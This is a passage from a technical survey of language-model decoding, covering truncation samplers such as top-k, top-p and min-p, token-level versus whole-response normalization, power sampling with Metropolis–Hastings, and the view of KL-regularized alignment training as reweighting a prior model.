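where r is the smaller retained mass divided by the larger one at each step. E denotes the average over texts drawn with whichever rule is stricter at that step. If every step were like the example, r would be 0.83 throughout, and the samplers would have an 84% chance of parting within ten tokens.

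Two identical responses get the same mark, so the average accuracy of the two rules can differ by at most the probability that their responses diverge. A small upper bound would show, without any grading, that the rules have similar average accuracy, but small bounds are hard to get. To guarantee a bound of 0.1 over 1,024 tokens, the retained masses must agree to within about 0.01% per step on average.

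Khanbayov and Kurban computed the bound for a grid of 39 settings: six each of top-k, top-p, ε-sampling, η-sampling, min-p and top-nσ, plus plain sampling, p-less and Top-H. The bound for the whole grid was at least 0.998 for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, which rules out almost nothing. A large value was to be expected, because the grid ran from nearly greedy settings to no truncation. But even rules with similar average retained masses had bounds of 0.993 to 0.998 over 1,024 tokens. Settings of the same rule could be much closer, with bounds as low as 0.10 between different values of k.

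The paired settings differed far less in accuracy than in the text they produced. Khanbayov and Kurban measured accuracy on GSM8K for eight pairs of settings with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 200 questions and five random seeds. A positive gap means the first setting in the pair was more accurate.

| Settings compared | Bound | Accuracy gap in points (95% interval) |
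|---|---|---|
| Min-p 0.05 and top-p 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.7 (0.0 to 3.4) |
| Top-k 10 and top-p 0.70 | 0.99 | −2.3 (−5.2 to 0.6) |
| ε-sampling 0.1 and η-sampling 0.0003 | 0.99 | 1.3 (−1.5 to 4.1) |
| Min-p 0.01 and min-p 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.3 (−1.5 to 4.1) |
| Top-k 10 and top-k 320 | 0.54 | 0.3 (−0.9 to 1.5) |
| Top-k 10 and top-k 80 | 0.52 | 0.3 (−0.8 to 1.4) |
| Top-p 0.98 and top-p 0.99 | 0.44 | −0.2 (−1.4 to 1.0) |
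| Top-k 80 and top-k 320 | 0.17 | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.4) |

Relative to its bound, the largest gap is in the first row, at 2.4% (0.017/0.71). Most pairs of responses diverged in wording, but many different wordings lead to the same answer. Every interval includes or touches zero, so none of these comparisons has a clear winner, but some intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of several points.

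These figures cover a narrow range of uses. The largest model in the project had about 20 billion parameters. Every task was a mathematics or science question with a short answer, whereas most truncation rules were meant for open-ended writing. On GSM8K, no response stopped before the length limit, so some of the divergence occurred after the answer. All the experiments used T = 1, so they did not test the central claim about min-p.

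### How many samples a comparison needs

Sharing tokens also makes an experiment more precise. A pair of responses that never diverges contributes a difference of zero, so chance affects the result only when the samplers choose different tokens. Compared with sampling independently on the same questions, this cut the variance of the measured gap between min-p and top-p on GSM8K by a factor of 3.8. For two other pairs of rules, the factor was only 1.3. The method requires full control over decoding, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

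Even with shared tokens, detecting a difference of one percentage point between min-p and top-p takes about 6,318 questions with one pair of responses each. No benchmark in the study is that large, but researchers can draw several pairs per question. With n questions and k pairs for each, the variance of the average gap is

(τ² + σ²/k) / n

Here σ² is the variance between repeated pairs for the same question, and τ² measures how much the true gap varies from question to question. More pairs per question shrink only the σ² term. On GSM8K, the best estimate of τ² was zero, so only the total number of pairs matters. Khanbayov and Kurban calculated requirements for 1, 8, 32 and about 210 pairs per question. The last column is 6,318 divided by the number of questions, rounded up.

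| Benchmark | Questions | Pairs per question, as calculated | Minimum by division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 8 | 5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 32 | 13 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 32 | 32 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 210 | 211 |

The figure for AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, is the least certain. It uses the variances measured on GSM8K, which may not hold for much harder problems. If τ² is at the top of its confidence range, detecting a one-point difference takes at least 73 questions, no matter how many responses the researchers draw, and AIME 2025 has only 30.

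### Gains reported for newer rules

Many reported improvements are about as small as these experiments can detect. Ding and colleagues compared min-k with top-k, top-p, min-p and top-nσ on four reasoning benchmarks, using LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. At a temperature of 1, min-k's scores ranged from 1.4 points below the best other rule to 1.1 points above it. Its largest lead was on GSM8K with the Llama model, where it scored 77.4% and top-p scored 76.3%. With one response to each of 1,319 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a 1.1-point lead could easily be due to chance.

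The comparison with top-nσ on the same model and benchmark is more convincing. Min-k scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher at all six temperatures from 1 to 10. With the Qwen model, the average lead was only 0.2 points, so the advantage may not hold for other models.

When a language model compared the Llama model's creative writing at T = 1 with greedy outputs, it chose the min-k text in 58.6% of cases and the min-p text in 53.4%. With 500 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Four people also judged 200 pairs of texts from min-k and top-nσ, preferring min-k 75 times and top-nσ 67 times, with 58 ties. This difference is not significant, as that would have required about 84 wins for one rule among the 142 decided pairs.

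There is less evidence at T = 1 for p-less and Top-H. Khanbayov and Kurban included both in their grid, but neither appears in the eight accuracy comparisons. In tests by Roush and colleagues at T = 3, the order in which temperature and truncation were applied mattered several times more than the choice among p-less, Top-H and min-p. P-less has the practical advantage of leaving the user nothing to tune.

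### Where a difference is best supported

The clearest differences appear when temperature is high and the software applies it before truncation. Ding and colleagues, who had no reason to favor min-p because it competed with their own rule, also found it more robust than top-p. On GSM8K with the Llama model, min-p scored 62.7% at T = 2 and top-p scored 46.6%. At T = 3, min-p scored 28.8% and top-p scored 2.5%. These differences of 16 and 26 points are far larger than the sampling error for a benchmark of this size.

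The temperature at which the choice of rule starts to matter depends on the model. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all five rules scored between 92.7% and 93.6% at T = 2. At T = 5, top-p dropped to 56.3% and min-p to 85.1%, while min-k still scored 93.6%.

The lead of min-k and top-nσ over min-p at such temperatures is harder to interpret. Each of the two keeps the same set of tokens at every temperature, and min-p would too if the software truncated before applying temperature. A fair test of the rules would use that order for all of them. Accuracy alone is also a poor reason to use a strict rule at T = 10, because greedy decoding is just as unaffected by temperature.

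High temperature is therefore worth using only if it brings useful variety. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B on GSM8K, trying 20 combinations of settings for min-p and 20 for top-p. They took a majority vote over several solutions and measured how varied the correct ones were. Min-p offered better combinations of accuracy and variety than top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for the highest accuracy and did not measure variety, so their findings do not contradict this. However, the min-p result comes from one small model and one benchmark.

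## Normalizing token by token or over whole responses

At each step, a truncation rule scales up the probabilities of all surviving tokens by the same factor, but the factor differs from step to step. The probabilities of two complete responses can therefore increase by different amounts, and the response that was less probable before truncation can become the more probable one.

### How rescaling can reverse an order

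Tan and colleagues give an example with three ordinary tokens, a, b and c, and an end token. The first token is a or b, each with probability 0.5. After that, the probabilities depend on the previous token:

| Previous token | a | b | c | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The response "aaa" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032, and "bbb" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024. Top-k with k = 2 allows both. After an a, it keeps a and the end token, with a retained mass of 0.8. After a b, it keeps b and the end token, with a retained mass of 0.7. Each response has three such steps, so rescaling gives "aaa" a probability of 0.032 / 0.8³ = 0.0625 and "bbb" a probability of 0.024 / 0.7³ = 0.070. This makes "bbb" more likely than "aaa", although top-k removed no token from either response.

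Let R(y) be the product of the probability masses retained at each step of a response y. Token-by-token normalization gives every surviving response the probability P(y) / R(y), so the responses scaled up most are those that pass through steps where the truncation rule discarded a lot of probability.

Whole-response normalization leaves the surviving token probabilities unchanged and divides only once, by the total probability C of all surviving responses. A surviving response y then has probability P(y) / C, so the ratio between any two surviving responses stays as it was in the model. In the example, the surviving runs of a's have total probability 1/3 and the surviving runs of b's have total probability 1/4, so C is 0.583, and "aaa" and "bbb" have probabilities 0.055 and 0.041. The probability that the first token is a becomes 0.57 instead of 0.50, because more of the text that can follow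 an a survives.

Token-by-token normalization can also leave probability on texts that never end. Suppose the probabilities after a b were 0.4 for b, 0.3 for c, 0.2 for the end token and 0.1 for a, and the same after a c. Top-k with k = 2 would then remove the end token at every step of every text that starts with b. Half of all samples would run forever, so the probabilities of all finite responses would sum to only 0.5. Whole-response normalization counts only finite responses, so their probabilities sum to 1 as long as C is finite, which Tan and colleagues assume. With truncation, C cannot exceed 1, but high temperatures raise small probabilities and can make the sum over infinitely many responses infinite. In practice, programs stop generating at a length limit.

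### How far apart the two distributions can be

Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, prove a limit on the difference. If responses have at most L tokens and the retained mass never falls below m, the KL divergence between the two distributions, in either direction, is at most

L × ln(1/m)

This result follows from bounding the ratio of a surviving response's two probabilities, which is R(y) / C. R(y) is a product of at most L retained masses, so it lies between m^L and 1. C is the average of R(y) over texts drawn token by token, so it lies in the same range. The logarithm of the ratio therefore has absolute value at most L ln(1/m), and so does its average. Gareev and colleagues also construct models for which the divergence grows in proportion to L.

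For top-p with p = 0.9 and 512 tokens, the bound is 54 nats. Top-k guarantees only that the k tokens it keeps have at least the probability they would have if all tokens were equally likely. With k = 50 and Pythia's vocabulary of 50,432 tokens, that probability is about 0.001, and the bound is about 3,500 nats. Gareev and colleagues ask whether this smaller distortion gives top-p its advantage over top-k. But the bounds describe the worst case, and Garcés Arias and colleagues found that both rules retain about 92% of the probability on average.

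### Metropolis–Hastings, step by step

C is a sum over more responses than anyone could list. One way around it would be to draw plain samples and throw away every one that contains a banned token. But if a rule retains 92% at each step, only about 1 in 10^18 plain samples of 500 tokens would survive. Both research groups therefore used independent Metropolis–Hastings, a method that needs only ratios of probabilities:

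1. Draw a response y with the ordinary truncation rule.
2. Draw another response y′ in the same way, without regard to y.
3. Replace y with y′ with probability min(1, R(y′) / R(y)). Otherwise keep y.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then output the current response.

The general formula for step 3 multiplies two ratios. The first, P(y′) / P(y), is how much more probable y′ is than y under the target. The second, [P(y) / R(y)] / [P(y′) / R(y′)], is how much more often the ordinary rule proposes y than y′. C cancels in the first ratio, and the P terms cancel in the product.

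In the example, R is 0.512 for "aaa" and 0.343 for "bbb". The rule proposes a move from "bbb" to "aaa" with probability 0.0625, and this move always succeeds. It proposes the opposite move with probability 0.070, and that move succeeds with probability 0.343 / 0.512 = 0.67, so it happens with probability 0.047. The two flows balance when "aaa" is 0.0625 / 0.047 = 1.33 times as common as "bbb", which is the model's own ratio of 0.032 to 0.024.

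### Worse text from Pythia

Gareev and colleagues compared the two normalizations on four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models trained only to predict text. For each setting they generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without any prompt, and divided them into 200 chains of 500 proposals. They scored the results with MAUVE, the automatic measure of similarity to human text, here on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the scores for the largest model:

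| Rule | Token by token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Top-k, k = 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

Without truncation the two methods are identical, so the gap of 0.05 in the first row is due to chance. Most of the other gaps are several times larger, and whole-response normalization did worse in most settings on all four models. It also produced texts that were more similar to each other.

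Gareev and colleagues offer three reasons. First, whole-response normalization favors short texts. Compared with the ordinary rule, it multiplies a response's probability by R(y) / C, and each additional token makes R(y) smaller. If each step retains 0.92 of the probability mass, 100 extra tokens shrink R(y) by a factor of about 4,200. Second, it favors texts that already have high probability under the model, which are often poor. Third, loops are so predictable that truncation removes little probability at each step. The ordinary rule therefore boosts loops less than other text, and whole-response normalization removes that relative penalty.

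The gap was probably larger because there was no prompt to fix the type of text in advance. Samples from the 1.4-billion-parameter model were mostly prose under the ordinary rule, but under whole-response normalization they included many source-code headers, license notices and import statements. Such boilerplate is very predictable, so its R is large. The human reference texts were web pages, and MAUVE scores a collection lower if it shifts toward code, even if the code is good.

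The chains may also have stopped before reaching their target distribution. Gareev and colleagues consider 500 proposals enough because MAUVE scores leveled off after about 100, but a chain can only return a text it has drawn. If R varies by many orders of magnitude, as it can over hundreds of tokens, 500 draws will seldom include the responses the target favors most. An exact sampler would probably favor short, predictable texts even more, so better sampling would not strengthen the case for whole-response normalization.

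### Little difference on an aligned model

Tan and colleagues found almost no difference between the two normalizations. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained on human preferences for helpfulness, and combined several truncation rules with temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. In every case, the Metropolis–Hastings procedure accepted more than 95% of proposals. An acceptance rate of 100% would mean the two distributions were the same. Their main finding, a trade-off between reward and probability under the prior model, also looked similar without the acceptance step.

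An acceptance rate of 95% is hard to reach. Once the chain has settled, about half of all proposals have a larger R than the current response and are always accepted. The other half must then be accepted about 90% of the time, so R can typically differ by only about 10% between two responses. Ten extra tokens at a retained mass of 0.98 would change R by 18%. The model must therefore have been so confident at most steps that truncation removed almost no probability.

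The procedure behind the figure also differs from the one for Pythia. Tan and colleagues repeatedly drew proposals from a stored set of 2,000 responses per setting, two for each of 1,000 prompts, instead of generating new ones. A proposal therefore nearly always answered a different prompt from the current response, and the chain could never reach a text outside the set. The 95% is indirect evidence about how the two normalizations would differ for a single prompt.

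Kempton and Burrell (2025) studied the factor 1 / R(y), which they call local normalization distortion. According to Khanbayov and Kurban's summary of their work, the factor's variation between responses matters, but its average does not. If R were 0.001 for every response, token-by-token normalization would apply the same factor of 1,000 to each, leaving the ratios between their probabilities unchanged.

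This could reconcile the two experiments. Without a prompt, a Pythia model can produce a one-line file or a 512-token essay, and R differs enormously between them. A confident aligned model that answers a request for help has less room to vary. But the two studies differ in training, prompts and procedure, so we can't tell which of these matters most. Running the same test on one model before and after alignment training would help isolate the effect of that training.

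Kempton and Burrell find that the distortion pulls decoding away from the best available combinations of quality and diversity, while Gareev and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount improves text. The disagreement depends largely on how quality is defined. If quality means the model's own log-probability and diversity means entropy, the proof that temperature gives the best compromise for a single token also applies to complete responses. Whole-response normalization then gives the best sum of the two among all distributions over the surviving responses, so any distortion makes that sum worse. Gareev and colleagues measured resemblance to human text, for which the model's probabilities are an unreliable guide, so a distortion can help by accident.

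### The power distribution

The same choice arises with temperature, which ordinarily rescales at every step. Rescaling once, over all responses, gives the power distribution:

P_α(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α, with α = 1/T

The sum runs over all possible responses, so α acts on the ratios between whole responses instead of those between single tokens.

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sampling at a low temperature does not produce this distribution. For example, if every response is exactly two tokens long, with probabilities of 0.44 for "ab", 0.28 for "ba", 0.28 for "bb" and zero for "aa", then the first token is "a" with probability 0.44 and "b" with probability 0.56.

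| | Weight of a | Weight of b | Probability that a comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 | 0.55 |
| Temperature, T = 0.5 | 0.44² = 0.194 | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 | 0.38 |

The power distribution favors a because "ab" is the most probable single response, while temperature favors b because it squares the combined probability of the two responses that start with b.

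Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as a single factor. Under the power distribution, the probability of the next token v is proportional to

p(v)^α × ζ(v)

where ζ(v) is the sum of P(continuation | v)^α over all possible continuations. Low temperature uses the same formula without ζ. In the example, only one continuation can follow a, so ζ(a) is 1. Two equally likely ones can follow b, so ζ(b) is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The factor therefore favors tokens after which the model is nearly certain how to go on. It is the same for every choice of the last token, where the two methods coincide.

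Ji and colleagues use an invented example to illustrate why normalizing over whole responses could help with reasoning. Asked for 2 + 2, a model starts to plan 40% of the time and guesses 60% of the time. Plans lead to the right answer 95% of the time and guesses 55% of the time, so plain sampling is right 71% of the time. Applying T = 0.25 token by token makes the model guess 83% of the time and raises its accuracy only to 74%. Applying α = 4 over whole responses gives the planned correct response a probability of 55% and raises accuracy to 86%. The numbers were chosen to suit the argument, but the example shows how a low temperature can make a bad first choice more likely.

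### Sampling from it

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with a different form of Metropolis–Hastings, which revises part of a response instead of proposing a new one. They use α = 4:

1. Extend the response by a block of up to 192 tokens, sampled at T = 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything from there on, again at T = 0.25.
3. Accept or reject the new version, with a probability that corrects for the difference between temperature sampling and the power distribution.
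4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

The correction in step 3 has the same form as before. At each step, temperature sampling divides by S = Σ p(u)^4, which is close to 1 when one token dominates and small when many have similar probabilities. Everything in the acceptance formula cancels except the product of S along the new ending divided by the product along the old one. The procedure is therefore more likely to accept endings in which one token dominated at each step.

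All this regeneration takes a lot of compute. Karan and Du estimate the number of generated tokens, relative to ordinary sampling, as the number of revisions per block times the response length, divided by four times the block length. For an average response of 679 tokens, that is 10 × 679 / (4 × 192) = 8.84. The formula is an approximation for responses with many blocks, but a 679-token response has only four. Revisions in these blocks regenerate an average of 96, 192, 288 and about 340 tokens, respectively. With ten revisions per block, the total is about 9,200 tokens, or 13.5 times the length of the response.

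Karan and Du tested the method on MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and the 198 highest-quality questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The table shows the percentage that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, answered correctly. The last row shows results for the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
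|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH500 without any training. But low temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling added, and whole-response normalization accounts for the other 5.8. On GPQA, whole-response normalization added 3.6 points, or seven questions.

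The paper's largest gap between power sampling and reinforcement learning exaggerates the benefit of power sampling. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 73.2% on HumanEval with power sampling and 13.4% after reinforcement learning. The original model scored 21.3% with plain sampling, so the training had made it worse at programming. Lowering the temperature alone raised the original model's score to 58.5%.

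A stronger argument for power sampling is that its responses are more varied than those of a model trained with reinforcement learning. Karan and Du drew several responses to each MATH500 problem and counted the problem as solved if any response was correct. The model trained with reinforcement learning gained little from extra attempts, while power sampling kept improving and, with many attempts, matched the untrained model. Ji and colleagues later measured how often eight responses to the same problem repeated an answer. The rate was 83% after reinforcement learning, 63% with their version of power sampling and 58% at low temperature.

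Probable responses are better here, while probable texts from Pythia were worse, partly because the tasks differ. A mathematics prompt fixes the subject and calls for one answer, and a more probable derivation is more often correct. With an empty prompt, a sampler can raise the probability by switching to boilerplate or stopping early. Karan and Du's sampler also stays fairly close to ordinary low-temperature text, since it makes only ten revisions per block. An exact power distribution should strongly favor short responses, yet the average length rose from 600 to 679 tokens. The measured gains may therefore come from this particular procedure as much as from the distribution it approximates.

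### Cheaper methods and a partial replication

Several groups looked for faster ways to reach the same target in 2026. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. They take the eight most probable candidates, generate eight short continuations of each, and choose among the candidates according to how probable the continuations are. A ratio of two estimates is biased, so they correct it with the jackknife, which recomputes the result with each continuation left out in turn. Without this correction, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average. In the slowest case for Karan and Du's sampler, a response took 2.5 minutes, while the new method took 0.22 minutes. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial responses side by side and copies the promising ones.

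Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) keep Karan and Du's procedure but change where it cuts the response. A random cut usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so the new ending merely rewords the old one. Their version cuts mostly where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, which they treat as a sign of a real choice between continuations. On MATH500, they regenerated the ending 16 times from each of several positions. After large jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% after the smallest jumps.

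Zhou and colleagues also reran the earlier methods, using their own code for the two that had none available. Each result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an average over 8 runs, except on AIME 2026, a set of olympiad-style problems, where it is an average over 64.

| Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's sampler | Estimating ζ | Sequential Monte Carlo | Cuts at entropy jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
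| MATH500 | 50.1 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| HumanEval | 31.0 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 51.2 | 55.2 | 59.9 |
| GPQA | 29.0 | 33.1 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 34.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

The gain on mathematics held up across five models, with Karan and Du's sampler beating low temperature on MATH500 by 2.2 to 5.1 points. The sampler also did better on HumanEval and AIME 2026 every time. But on GPQA it scored slightly below low temperature with four of the models and improved only Qwen3-8B, by 1.2 points, so that gain did not hold up. Ji and colleagues report an even clearer failure on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, which scored 43.0% at low temperature, 34.5% with Karan and Du's sampler and 36.4% with their own. Their Qwen2.5 7B results for the older methods match Karan and Du's to the last digit, so those results do not count as a second replication.

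Extra computation could also explain some of the gains, since simpler methods can use it too. Ji and colleagues generated 16 answers to each MATH500 problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and took the most common one. This scored 78.9%, compared with 75.8% for their own method and 74.8% for Karan and Du's, though it did worse than both on GPQA. Sixteen responses take little more computation than the 13.5 computed above. Zhou and colleagues compared their sampler with drawing responses until they had used as many tokens as the sampler, then keeping the one with the highest average log-probability. Their sampler won all six comparisons when the simpler method used plain sampling, and five of six when it used low temperature.

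### When the most probable response is wrong

Power sampling can only help if correct responses tend to be more probable than incorrect ones. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, make this exact for a single question. Let A(α) be the probability that a response drawn from the power distribution is correct. Then

dA/dα = A(α) × (1 − A(α)) × δ(α)

where δ(α) is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. Raising α improves accuracy while δ is positive and reduces it while δ is negative. As α grows without limit, only the most probable response matters, and accuracy approaches 1 or 0 depending on whether that response is right.

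This can happen even on questions the model usually answers correctly. Suppose the model has six ways of writing a correct solution, each with probability 0.1, and one incorrect solution with probability 0.4. Plain sampling is right 60% of the time. With α = 2, the weights are 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for the correct solutions and 0.16 for the incorrect one, so accuracy drops to 27%, and with α = 4 it drops to 2%. A majority vote over many plain samples would almost always find the right answer, because it counts all six correct solutions together.

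Xiao and colleagues tested five values of α from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was highest at α = 16 on one question and already perfect at α = 2 on another. On average, accuracy was 13 percentage points lower with α = 2 than with the best value for each question, and 17 points lower with the usual α = 4. These gaps are somewhat exaggerated because each question's best value was chosen using the same responses used to measure its accuracy. Their method adjusts α for each question, using agreement between sampled answers as a proxy for correctness, and they report that it consistently beats a fixed value.

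*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) supplements probability with a second signal, the network depth at which the model's prediction for each token settles. This signal alone barely separates correct from incorrect responses. Adding it to the power distribution raised accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and test, typically by about 4 points.

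*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) also argues that power sampling can worsen answers chosen from several samples, even when it makes correct responses more probable on average. For example, if two questions each have one competing wrong answer, power sampling might change the probability of a correct response from 0.55 to 0.45 on the first and from 0.05 to 0.40 on the second. The average rises from 0.30 to 0.425, but a majority vote over many samples, which used to get the first question right, now gets both wrong. In experiments with several models and reasoning tests, ordinary power sampling produced large and inconsistent losses when the final answer depended on several samples. The paper attributes these losses to probability concentrating on a few dominant responses and to the same α affecting some questions far more than others. Its alternative method, which ranks the responses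 to each question against each other and limits how much the most probable ones can gain, removed the losses and kept some of the improvements.

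## The aligned model as a reweighted prior

The power distribution reweights each response by a power of the model's own probability. Training on human preferences also reweights whole responses, but by a reward. If the training reaches its goal, a short formula gives the aligned model's probabilities from the prior's probabilities and the rewards. The same formula provides a way to strengthen or weaken the training's effect during sampling.

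The usual procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from a model that developers have already trained on examples of good responses. This model is the prior. People compare pairs of its responses, and another network learns to predict their choices by giving each response y a reward r(y). Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

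exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

so a response whose reward is 1 higher wins 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards.

### The optimum

Reward alone is a poor goal. The distribution with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the best response, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the prior P. For a given prompt, the goal is to find the distribution Q that maximizes

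J(Q) = Σ Q(y) r(y) − β KL(Q‖P)

where the sum runs over all responses and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(Q) = β Σ Q(y) ln [P(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Q(y)]

The numerator becomes a probability distribution once it is divided by its sum, Z = Σ P(y) exp(r(y)/β). Let

Q_β(y) = P(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Then

J(Q) = β ln Z − β KL(Q‖Q_β)

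Only the last term depends on Q, and it is zero only when Q equals Q_β, so Q_β is the unique optimum. Any other distribution falls short of the maximum score by exactly β KL(Q‖Q_β). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states this identity. The proof has the same form as the one for temperature, with distance from the prior in place of entropy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies: curt, neutral and warm. The prior gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.15, gives the aligned model's probabilities, shown in the third row below.

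| β | Curt | Neutral | Warm | Average reward | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the prior) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With β = 1, this aligned model scores J = 0.77. The unchanged prior scores 0.50, and a model that always gives the warm reply scores −0.30, because its reward of 2 is smaller than its penalty of 2.30.

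### What β does to variety

Z cancels when one compares two responses:

Q_β(y) / Q_β(y′) = [P(y) / P(y′)] × exp([r(y) − r(y′)] / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two conclusions from this ratio. First, when β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the prior's ratio by e^10, or about 22,000. Second, equal rewards leave the prior's ratio unchanged. If the prior gives one correct proof a probability of 0.1 and another 0.001, and both earn the same reward, the first stays 100 times as probable at every β. A model that loses variety during training may therefore have optimized its objective correctly.

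Alignment can also widen the distribution. In the example with β = 1, entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.09 nats because the rewards favor replies that had low probability under the prior. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that the reward, the prior and the distribution of human responses together determine whether the optimum is more concentrated than human writing.

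### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The prior model supplies the initial beliefs, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence for each response, and the aligned model is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are 6 to 1 in favor of the curt reply over the warm one. The evidence favors the warm reply by a factor of 7.39, so the posterior odds are 1.23 to 1 in favor of the warm reply.

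On this view, training is variational inference, which means adjusting a network until its distribution is close to a posterior that nobody can sample from directly. Decoding methods can target the same posterior without changing the network. The simplest method samples responses from the prior and discards the unacceptable ones. If the only requirement is that a response contain no curse words, the remaining responses follow the prior restricted to clean text.

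Viewing the aligned model as a reweighted prior separates two ways alignment can fail. The target distribution may be wrong, for example because the reward model misjudges some responses, or the trained network may approximate a correct target poorly. Better optimization cannot correct a bad reward, and lowering β can make it more harmful.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β and does not yet explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula does produce this relation in some cases. If rewards under the prior follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the optimum's average reward exceeds the prior's by exactly s√(2 KL). In the table above, the gain in average reward divided by the square root of the KL divergence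 stays between 0.99 and 1.06. However, these calculations compare optima for different values of β, and a model partway through training may not match any of them.

### Recovering the reward

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln [Q_β(y) / P(y)] + β ln Z

For the three replies with β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding ln Z = 0.77 recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. In practice nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-ratios alone give the differences between rewards.

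Rafailov and colleagues prove that only those differences matter, because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted human choices nor the optimal model. Their training method, DPO, uses this fact to avoid needing a separate reward model. It substitutes β times the log-ratio for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model so that the formula predicts people's choices. At the start of training, the model equals the prior, so every log-ratio is zero and the predicted probability of each choice is 50%. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, most strongly when the rejected response has the higher implied reward.

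Tan and colleagues call the implied score a "secret" reward and apply the idea to aligned models in general, including those trained without an explicit reward. Almost any two models have an implied reward, because if both give every response some probability, there is a reward for which one is the optimum relative to the other. An implied reward is therefore not evidence that training succeeded or that the reward matches what people want. If β is unknown, the log-ratios also do not determine the scale of the reward.

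### When trained models miss the optimum

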